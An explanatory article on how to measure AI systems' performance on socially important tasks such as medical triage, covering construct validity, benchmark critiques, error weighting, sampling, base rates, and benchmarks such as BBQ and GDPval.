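# Measuring how well AI systems perform socially important tasks

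## What it means to measure an AI system's performance on a task

An evaluation of an AI system tests how well the system does some kind of work. Evaluators give it examples of the work, mark its responses, add up the marks and draw a conclusion. People use evaluations to choose between products, or to decide whether a hospital or a law firm should rely on one at all. Adding up the marks is easy, but drawing a conclusion is hard, because getting 90% of the questions right does not by itself show that a system gives good advice.

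### The basic terms

An *AI system* is a *model*, the trained network that produces the text of each reply, together with its instructions, tools, settings and interface. In a hypothetical triage assistant, a chat assistant that advises members of the public whether to seek medical care, the instructions might be to ask about age and pregnancy, and the tools might include a directory of local clinics. Two companies could use the same model and build assistants of very different quality.

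A model and a system built on it can fail in different ways. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that makes up facts. It may invent a historical fact when used on its own, and a refund policy when used in a customer-service chatbot. A model's high rank on a public leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a company's product built on it will work, because the company's own data, its filters and longer conversations can all cause failures that didn't occur in the leaderboard's tests.

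A *task* is a piece of work with a purpose, a setting and a standard for doing it well. Telling a parent at two in the morning whether a child's fever needs hospital care is a task, but medicine as a whole is not. A *test item* is one concrete instance of a task, such as a message from a 58-year-old man whose chest has felt tight since breakfast. The *reference answer* is what the grader marks the reply against. It may be a single answer ("call an ambulance") or, as Singapore AISI points out, a set of criteria, such as urging an ambulance and not suggesting that he wait to see. A *benchmark* is a collection of test items, such as two hundred of these messages, with a fixed rule for scoring them.

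A *construct* is the quality that evaluators want to measure, such as "gives safe medical advice". They can't observe it directly, as they can the number of seconds a reply takes. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework that borrows from psychological testing theory, requires evaluators to decide first whether their claim is about a criterion (roughly, something they can observe) or a construct. A claim about a construct needs an extra argument that the test items are relevant to it.

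Suppose the triage assistant scores 90%, 89% and 91% on three runs of the same benchmark. The measurement has good *reliability* because repeating it gives nearly the same result. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from the score. If doctors wrote all 200 messages in clinical vocabulary, the three scores are poor evidence of how well the assistant handles messages from frightened people who type badly, even though the scores agree. The same scores could be good evidence for a narrower conclusion, such as how well it handles messages written by doctors, because validity belongs to the conclusion rather than the benchmark.

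### From construct to claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a chain that runs from a phenomenon (their word for a construct) to a task, a metric for scoring the task, and finally a claim. Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it matches the reference answer. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths. They have more reservations about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of a similar kind, which suggests *contamination*, meaning that test items or their answers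 were in the models' training data.

Any link in the chain can break. Suppose the makers of the triage assistant want to claim that it gives safe medical advice. If they leave "safe" vague, the chain breaks before anyone has written a question, because colleagues can mean different things by the word. One might call an assistant safe if it never misses an emergency, while another might also require that it not send people with colds to hospital. Suppose they settle on "recommends the right level of care" and write 200 messages to test it. If every message neatly lists the relevant symptoms, the link from construct to task breaks, because real users leave symptoms out and the assistant has to ask about them.

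The link from task to metric breaks if the metric only counts right answers. Suppose 20 of the 200 messages describe emergencies. One version of the assistant catches all 20 but also sends 20 people with minor complaints to hospital. Another handles every minor complaint correctly but tells all 20 people with emergencies to stay at home. Both versions get 180 messages right, so both score 90%. The last link, from metric to claim, breaks if the company then announces that its assistant is as safe as a nurse without having tested nurses on the same messages.

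A model can score well on a test without having learned the task the test is meant to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, studied by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the tube. When the researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The accuracy figure did not reveal this shortcut, which is no help in diagnosing patients who have not yet been treated.

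### Why chess and arithmetic are easier to test

Very little of the work that people most want to hand to AI systems is as easy to check as a chess game or a sum. A chess game ends with a clear result and a sum has one right answer, so a computer can check thousands of either overnight.

The results of an AI system's advice may become known late or never. The company behind the triage assistant will usually not learn what happened to the man it told to stay at home. An auditor may not look at a tax return for years, if ever. So evaluators mostly grade the advice itself rather than its results, and they need experts to say what good advice looks like.

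Experts can disagree about whether an AI system has done a task well, and when they do, no system can agree with all of them. In HealthBench, a large dataset for evaluating medical AI, physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 such judgements across 29,511 cases and disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. The general strictness or leniency of individual physicians accounts for only 2.4% of the variation, so replacing the strict ones would change almost nothing. Some 81.8% of the variation remains at the level of the individual case.

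The same problem affects some kinds of legal work more than others. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) compares several kinds and finds that AI systems are easier to test on tasks where people can easily identify a correct answer and observe the relevant information. The tasks that are easiest to test are often not the ones people are worried about. Sorting documents by area of law is easier to test than drafting a court filing, which has no single correct version because reasonable lawyers choose different strategies, but a system that could draft filings well would matter far more to the profession.

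Some errors also do more harm than others. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kiri Wagstaff, who compared two long-used machine learning tasks, telling species of iris apart and telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for irises, but even 99% may be too low for mushrooms that somebody means to eat. Although both accuracies are on the same scale from 0 to 100, their average has no clear meaning.

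On some tasks, an AI system's performance also depends on the people using it. Medical advice, for example, works only if the person understands it and acts on it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that writes code that runs correctly but that users often misunderstand and misapply. Testing only the code would miss this problem. The paper cites Rauh and colleagues, who found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) considered how people and the system interact.

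The greatest difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court may use a tool to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. If the judge detains the defendant, the prediction cannot be tested. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier human decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

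In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and the tool's predictions prove right for 54 of them, or 90%. The other 40 are detained, so there is no outcome to compare the predictions with. The tool's accuracy over the whole group could be anywhere from 54%, if it was wrong about all 40, to 94%, if it was right about all of them. The evaluator can't assume 90% accuracy for the detained defendants, because they presumably differed from those the judge released.

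Child welfare has the same gap. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only in cases that the agency chose to investigate. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where nobody ever observes whether some patients would have recovered. The researchers score the certain cases in the usual way. For the uncertain ones, they use experts' guesses about what would have happened, which they admit are imperfect. That seems better than dropping those patients from the test, but it brings back the problem of experts who disagree.

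### How benchmarks came to stand for general ability

Raji and colleagues trace the practice of ranking machines on a shared test to the early 1960s, when computer buyers began to compare machines by how they ran sample jobs. In the mid-1980s, IBM and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, brought a similar arrangement to speech recognition and machine translation. Everyone got the same public training data, and a referee scored the entries of enrolled competitors. Researchers who had seen results twice a year could now check their progress every hour. These were narrow tests of practical jobs, and it was fairly clear what a good score meant.

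Raji and colleagues object to how researchers later began to present benchmarks as tests of general ability, and they give ImageNet and GLUE as examples. ImageNet is a huge collection of photographs with labels for the objects in them, and one of its creators described it as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". GLUE is a set of tests that its creators presented as a measure of general language understanding. The contents of both were chosen rather haphazardly. About 45% of the images in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds such as licensing. In 2021 Microsoft nonetheless called a model's success on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, "an important milestone toward general AI".

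The title of their paper comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Adding more rooms would not make that claim true, and they think adding more data to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability. They do not deny that ImageNet and GLUE were useful, but they advise keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities by other means, such as analysing the errors a system makes. Their argument relies mostly on how people built and described the two benchmarks, and much less on measurements of how badly the scores predicted performance elsewhere. It therefore shows that a claim to general ability needs evidence beyond the benchmark's name, but not that the claim is false for any given model.

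Many publications have since made criticisms of this kind. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 100 from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Critics particularly doubt professional exams as benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose work is in the collection, object that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that such exams overemphasize what language models happen to be good at. Another team compared clinicians' stated needs with the available medical benchmarks and found none for the tasks the clinicians wanted most urgently.

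By 2025 these systems were in everyday use, and Weidinger and colleagues called for a science of evaluation, not just better benchmarks. In their account, a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses. Its instruments give consistent results, and those results hold outside the laboratory, which is called *external validity*. It also improves its instruments over time. Early thermometers disagreed, for example, and the effort to make them agree taught people something about temperature. For the triage assistant, a hypothesis might be that it fails mostly when users leave out a symptom. Evaluators could test that on written messages, check the results against real conversations, and rewrite the messages if the results differed. They have little chance to do any of this with a benchmark that everyone expects to be obsolete in a few months.

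They also explain why generative AI is hard to test. Its makers design it to be open-ended, so there is no obvious list of things to test. The same question can get different answers on different days. People may talk to one system for months, and a single exchange will not show how that affects them. They propose drawing on the history of drug and car testing and breaking vague targets into parts. "Misinformation", for example, covers whether a statement is false, whether people believe it and how it spreads, which each need a different kind of study. This programme has yet to produce results, and it would cost money. Running HELM, a broad suite of tests, once on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

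### What 445 benchmarks look like up close

Bean and colleagues studied how common the weak links are. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also sorted, the model wrongly excluded one relevant paper and kept eight irrelevant ones. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, excluded some more, and answered a fixed list of questions about the final 445.

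| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| A definition of the construct | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| A contested concept behind the definition | 47.8% of those definitions |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% of benchmarks |
| Some evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% of benchmarks |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% of benchmarks |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of benchmarks |

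A complete real-world task is one that a person would actually want done, such as turning a plain-language request into a correct database query. Far more benchmarks (40.7%) used at least some tasks that researchers had invented for testing than used complete real-world tasks. Exact match was by far the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of benchmarks. It suits arithmetic, but it is hard to see how it could score a conversation about chest pain.

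These percentages are more trustworthy if two experts would give the same answers about the same paper. The team checked this on a random sample of 46 papers and reported an average kappa of 0.524. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, the version they used is twice the share of matching answers, minus one. Reviewers gave matching answers 80.5% of the time on whether a paper compared its models with people, so kappa is 2 × 0.805 − 1, or 0.61, which is decent. They matched only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined its construct at all, which gives a kappa of 0.07, barely better than chance.

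So the figure for human comparisons is fairly solid, while the 78.2% for definitions deserves little weight. The finding on real-world tasks is somewhere between the two in reliability. Reviewers chose the same answer only 31.7% of the time, but they had several options, and many of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring ones such as "partly real" and "representative". The low agreement also means that specialists cannot readily tell which tests resemble real work. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, where some of the more realistic medical and legal tests may well have appeared.

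Governments have also taken up the subject. In December 2025, the network of national AI safety institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites both Weidinger and Bean and advises evaluators to define their construct before they run an evaluation. It also warns that deciding to automate the scoring can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

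The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It does not cover how to build new ones, how to interpret the results, or how to find out whether people do better work with an AI system than without it. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a consensus that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but no agreement on how to do so. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments, the US federal standards agency NIST describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

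## Writing down the claim the evaluation must support

The makers of the triage assistant will probably start by asking whether it gives good medical advice. "Good" is too vague to test, so they need a claim that a result could prove wrong, such as "the assistant tells fewer than 5% of users with an emergency to wait". *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

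After asking its follow-up questions, the assistant recommends one of four actions: get emergency care now, see a doctor within a day, book an ordinary appointment, or treat the problem at home. The user can ignore the recommendation.

### From a vague idea to a number

Political scientists have long had trouble with widely used words like "democracy" because people define them differently. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science.

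The first level is the *background concept*, which is everything people might mean by a phrase. "Good medical advice" could mean advice that is accurate, kind, cautious or easy to follow. Evaluators narrow this to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition that ties the phrase to things people can observe. For the triage assistant, the definition might be that the recommended action is at least as urgent as the patient's condition requires, and at most one step more urgent. This definition leaves out kindness, and because it is explicit, anyone who thinks kindness should be included can object.

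The third level is the *measurement instruments*, which are used to apply the definition in practice. Here they would include the instructions for the doctors who mark the replies and the rule for combining their marks. The fourth level is the *measurements*, such as one doctor's mark of "one step too low" for the reply to message 47.

Separating the levels makes it easier to see what an argument is about. Wallach and colleagues give the example of counting patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, to measure how often a system produces text that demeans social groups. Someone might notice that the list of patterns omits slurs, or a disabled person might point out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Both omissions are faults in the definition. A bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument, and only someone who reads the code is likely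 to find it. Patients and nurses can argue about the definition of good triage without reading any code.

A full claim needs more than a definition of the concept. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) put every measurement task in the form "measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*." For the triage assistant, this could mean measuring the percentage (amount) of missed emergencies (concept) in complete conversations (instances) from all the conversations that users with an emergency start in an ordinary month (population).

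Changing any of the four parts can change the answer. If the instances are single replies instead of complete conversations, an assistant that sensibly asks "does the pain spread to your arm?" before sending for an ambulance would get a bad mark for its first reply. The population also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a search engine that sometimes produces stereotypes. If testers deliberately try to provoke stereotypes, their results will greatly overestimate how often typical users see them. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their template does not help anyone decide what to measure or what to do about the result.

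### Five claims inside "good medical advice"

"It gives good medical advice" could mean at least five different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. It knows the facts | Its answers to medical questions, marked against reference answers |
| 2. It names the right action when it has a full case | Its recommendations on complete written cases, marked against doctors' judgements |
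| 3. Users choose the right action after talking to it | A study in which ordinary people talk to it and then choose what to do |
| 4. Patients fare better with it than with no advice | A randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to use it or not and compares their health afterwards |
| 5. Patients fare better than with what they use now | A randomized trial against the nurse phone line, search engine or other chatbot they would otherwise use |

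A system can know the facts and still recommend the wrong action. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied the circumstances of each case in 16 ways and compared the 960 responses with urgency levels that three physicians had assigned independently. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the product recommended too little care in 52% of true emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a case with symptoms of early respiratory failure, in which the product explained the danger and then advised the patient to wait. The explanation would have earned credit on a test of factual knowledge.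 Newer products may do much better, but finding out would require testing their recommendations.

Real users leave out facts that a written case would include, and some will decide that the assistant is overreacting, so the second claim does not establish the third. In an Oxford trial of medical chatbots, people using the chatbots did worse than the chatbots did alone.

Even if users choose correctly, their health may not improve as a result. The clinic may have no appointments, and most sore throats get better whatever anyone does. An assistant that is better than no help may also be worse than an experienced nurse on the phone. A health service that plans to replace its nurse line with the assistant needs evidence for the fifth claim.

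The cheaper tests are still worth running, because a trial that finds no benefit does not by itself show what went wrong. Results on the second and third claims would show the company whether to improve the advice or the way the assistant explains it. An assistant that does badly on complete written cases probably isn't ready for a trial. But a company that has tested only written cases should make only the second claim.

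### Deciding in advance which errors matter most

Suppose 1,000 people use each of two assistants, and 50 people in each group have an emergency. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the assistants can make only two kinds of error, missing an emergency and sending someone to hospital needlessly.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Needless hospital visits, out of 950 other users | 30 | 98 |
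| Users who get correct advice | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |
| Total harm, if one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless visits | 1,030 | 198 |

Assistant A is more accurate but does about five times as much harm as B. The figure of 50 is a judgement that people will disagree about, but the disagreement hardly matters here, because B does less harm as long as a missed emergency is at least four times as bad as a needless visit. If B had sent 500 people to hospital needlessly, the exact figure would matter a great deal.

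Trauma care already sets different limits for the two kinds of error. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* cites guidance from the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee that *undertriage* (giving patients less urgent care than they need) should be at most 5%, while *overtriage* (giving them more) may be acceptable up to 35%. The Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10% undertriage. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, a study of a real symptom-advice system, the researchers set three limits before their analysis: under 5% for urgent undertriage, under 15% for nonurgent undertriage and under 30% for overtriage. They found no authoritative standard for such advice, so they relied partly on the trauma guidance. They also considered zero urgent undertriage unrealistic without a physical examination.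 Trauma care is rather different from giving advice by chat, but readers can see where the limits came from.

The company should set its limits before it sees the results. The Dutch and American limits both come from respectable sources, so if the triage assistant missed 7% of emergencies, the company could cite the Dutch limit to say it passed, while a competitor could cite the American limit to say it failed.

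The company also has to specify the denominator of each percentage. Assistant B sends 98 of the 950 users without an emergency to hospital, which is about 10%. Those 98 are also 67% of the 146 users it sends to hospital. B would therefore meet a 30% limit on overtriage under the first definition but exceed it under the second.

A limit can also be too strict for anyone to meet. According to the Taipei study, no inclusive trauma system in the world meets the undertriage limits while keeping overtriage acceptable. Before choosing a pass mark, the company should therefore find out how often the existing nurse line misses emergencies. Otherwise, it may reject an assistant that would have been an improvement.

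### Checking that the test measures the right thing

Psychologists have developed several ways to check whether a test measures what its makers intend. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a depression questionnaire and then applies them to MedQA, a benchmark of questions from US medical licensing exams.

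*Content* evidence shows whether the test covers the whole subject. One review of the depression questionnaire found that it covered six of the nine official criteria well, two partly, and agitation not at all. The makers of the triage assistant could compare their test messages with real ones. If a third of real users ask about children and none of the test messages are about children, the test has a gap.

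*Criterion* evidence shows whether scores predict something important outside the test. Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten real patient records in which the treating physician had needed the same knowledge. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases. It got 29% of the cases right when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, so a correct exam answer barely helped predict how it would do with a similar patient. Across the seven models in their table, rankings on the exam and on real cases are almost unrelated. The models are now old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and the researchers accept that their matching method may not be the best one. The company could run a similar check on the triage assistant, to see whether versions that score well on written messages also have fewer users who turn up in an emergency department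 days after the assistant told them to stay at home.

*Convergent* evidence comes from agreement with other tests of the same thing. The company might hire actors to play patients and see whether the same versions of the assistant score highest. This second test should use a different grader, since sharing an automated grader might itself make the two triage tests agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to produce similar rankings, and sharing this grading method predicted similarity better than being intended to measure the same concept.

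Evidence about *consequences* covers what happens when people use the test. If the company rewards its engineers only for reducing missed emergencies, they can get a perfect score by making the assistant send everyone to hospital. Wallach and colleagues also include effects on people the test leaves out. If every test message is in English, for example, the company has little reason to improve the assistant's advice in other languages.

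*Discriminant* evidence shows that the scores don't simply track something else. Doctors who mark the triage assistant's replies might prefer long, fluent ones, so a version could score higher by writing better without giving better advice. The company could check this by asking the doctors to mark short and long replies that recommend the same action.

### BBQ, a bias test that partly measures reasoning

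The BBQ benchmark is designed to test whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at detecting missing information.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. On a scale where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly or are exactly reversed, BBQ's average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, was 0.07 to 0.23. 林 (2026), in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, a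 Taiwanese press report on the study, describes the ability involved as reading comprehension, although the paper calls it reasoning. 林 adds that a biased model could pass BBQ if it is good at spotting trick questions.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, reached a similar result with 100 models released by March 2025. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. But its safety benchmarks mostly test whether models refuse harmful requests, so a biased model could do well on them. Desai and colleagues did include other bias benchmarks, but these often disagreed with one another, which makes them a poor standard for judging BBQ. The team also did not correct for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. BBQ accuracy therefore seems to measure reasoning to a considerable extent, but neither study shows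 that it fails to measure bias.

BBQ also has a *bias score*, which deals with part of the problem. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the test for the Philippines, explains that this score takes account of whether a model's answers follow the stereotype. A model that guesses "John" and "Maria" equally often would have low accuracy but a bias score near zero. However, Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. A company could improve that number by making its model better at reasoning, without making it any less biased.

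### Whether defining the concept first is worth the trouble

Defining concepts takes time, people disagree about the definitions, and AI has advanced a long way without them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks and has called them "the mistake that made machine learning" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). But in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he points out that they drove progress for decades without following any scientific principles. He attributes this to rankings carrying over from one dataset to another. The main image-recognition designs of the 2010s ranked in the same order on ImageNet and on ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could, although their accuracy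 figures did not carry over.

This is a good reason not to demand a long document for every test. A company choosing between two versions of its triage assistant may only need to know which is better. But a hospital deciding whether to close its nurse line needs to know how many emergencies the assistant will miss, and that kind of number does not carry over. Hardt also warns that rankings are less stable on the multi-task benchmarks now common for language models. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change how the best ones rank.

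An evaluation needs a clear definition of what it measures even when people disagree about that definition, because otherwise the people who build or grade the test have to choose their own. A textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab acknowledges that researchers still debate what "reasoning" means for an AI system, but warns that without clear definitions "validity analysis has no target". Similarly, doctors and patients may never agree on how cautious a triage assistant should be. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of stereotyping that defined the term only broadly. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have decided differently. In a triage test without a definition, one nurse might accept "go to hospital to be safe" for a mild fever while another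 marks it wrong, and the final score would not show the difference.

Wallach and colleagues argue from examples like these and don't test whether teams that define their concepts first produce better evaluations. But the definitions can take little work to write. Wallach and colleagues expect teams to revise them as practical problems come up, so the triage company could start with a single page. If its doctors are split between two definitions, the company can score the same replies under both. It can settle the disagreement later if the assistant passes under both, but buyers should know before they rely on the assistant if it passes under only one.

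## Choosing test tasks that represent the real work

A claim about the triage assistant refers to a population, such as all the conversations that users start in an ordinary month. The company can't test the assistant on every one, so it has to pick some. How it picks them determines whether the score is evidence about the rest.

### Drawing a sample from a list of real cases

Suppose the company hopes to replace a health service's nurse phone line. The population is all 40,000 calls to the line last year. The company needs a list of those calls, which statisticians call a *sampling frame*, and picks from it at random so that nobody can favour the tidy or memorable calls. In a simple random sample of 600, every call has the same chance of selection, and the assistant's score on the 600 is a fair estimate of its score on all 40,000.

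Simple random samples contain few rare cases. If nurses sent an ambulance to 5% of callers, only about 30 of the 600 calls will be ambulance cases, and one extra mistake will lower the assistant's score on them by more than three percentage points. To avoid this, the company draws a *stratified sample*, sorting the calls into groups, called strata, and drawing at random within each. It can sort them by what the nurse advised, even though it doesn't know for certain which callers had an emergency.

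| What the nurse advised | Calls last year | Calls sampled | Real calls per sampled call | Assistant's advice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 80% |
| Doctor within a day | 8,000 | 200 | 40 | 90% |
| Ordinary appointment or home care | 30,000 | 200 | 150 | 96% |

Weighting each of these scores by its group's share of all calls gives 0.05 × 80 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.75 × 96, or 94%, which is the right figure for the service as a whole. The plain average is about 89%, but it gives ambulance calls a third of the weight when they make up only 5% of calls. The 80% score on ambulance calls is more worrying than the overall figure, and the company can trust it much more if it comes from 200 ambulance calls than from 30.

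Weights also affect how much each mistake counts. Suppose doctors review the sample and find one call in the home-care group where both the nurse and the assistant missed a heart attack. That call represents 150 real ones, while a mistake in the ambulance group represents 10. One call is too few for a reliable estimate, so the company should sample more of the home-care group before it draws a conclusion.

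The list may be a poor guide to how people will use the assistant. People who phone a nurse may be older than people who would type to a chatbot, and few calls in July are about flu. A recording also has answers only to the questions the nurse asked, so if the assistant asks about something else, someone has to play the caller. Once the assistant is in use, even on a small scale, its own conversations make a better list.

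### What other test items are good for

Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, let alone a random sample of them.

Many evaluators use a *convenience sample*, meaning whatever is easiest to get. For the triage company, that might be posts from a public health forum or cases its doctors remember. Doctors tend to remember strange cases and forget routine sore throats. Such a sample is fine early in development, when the team wants to know what fails but not yet how often.

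Exam questions have agreed answers and usually records of how people scored. They are an easy way to find gaps in knowledge, since an assistant that fails a medical licensing exam is probably missing facts it needs. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can do the work, because the exam's writers have already picked out the relevant facts and put them in clinical language, which is a large part of what a triage nurse does on the phone.

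Invented cases can include dangers too rare to turn up in a year of real calls. They also let testers keep the symptoms fixed and change one circumstance at a time, much as Ramaswamy and colleagues did when they ran each of their 60 cases in 16 versions. Newly written cases can't have been in a model's training data, and they contain nobody's medical records. But the writers decide how common each kind of case is, so if the assistant misses 10 of 100 invented emergencies, the company can't conclude that it will miss 10% of real ones. The company learns only that the assistant can miss emergencies, and perhaps which kinds.

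### Base rates

The *base rate* of a condition is how common it is among the people a system will serve. Testers often build test sets in which half the cases have the condition, because they want plenty of cases with it and plenty without it. Some of the resulting figures are badly misleading about how the system will perform in real use.

Suppose the company adds a detector that alerts an on-call doctor when a user may have a serious heart problem. Its *sensitivity*, the share of heart problems it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of other cases it doesn't flag, are both 90%. The table compares 1,000 cases from a balanced test set with 1,000 real users, 2% of whom have a heart problem.

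| | Balanced test set | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Heart problems | 500 | 20 |
| Other cases | 500 | 980 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% | 18 ÷ 116 = about 15% |

The same detector classifies 90% of cases correctly in both columns, but nine in ten of its alerts are real on the test set, compared with fewer than one in six in actual use. A doctor who finds 18 real cases among 116 alerts may start to ignore the alerts. The detector could still be worth using if each check takes two minutes, since it catches 18 of the 20 people in danger.

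Anyone who knows the base rate can work this out without a new test. If the base rate is *p*, the share of alarms that are correct is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 2%, this is 0.018 ÷ 0.116. By the same formula, the company would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 98% for half the alarms to be real, assuming the base rate stays the same and sensitivity stays at 90%.

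The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in real use as in the test, but they may not be. If the testers filled their set with textbook heart attacks and head colds, the test was too easy. Many of the 980 real users will have indigestion or a panic attack, which can look a lot like a heart problem.

### GDPval, a test drawn from the whole economy

Unlike the calls to a nurse line, the tasks that professionals do at work aren't all listed anywhere. GDPval, a benchmark from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, is an unusually broad attempt to represent those tasks without a complete list.

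Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. They took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had a model label each task as digital or not. An occupation counted as computer work if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting tasks by importance, relevance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

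The occupations in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) include lawyers, nurses and software developers, but also concierges and recreation workers. Private detectives appear under retail trade because the team assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation.

The team then recruited professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the finished work a professional produced. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from a firm that tests AI models, reproduces a task for an audio technician with a touring band. The technician has to draw a one-page stage plan showing where five musicians' microphones and monitor speakers go, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The tasks take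 a professional about seven hours on average, and each task went through at least three rounds of human review. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation.

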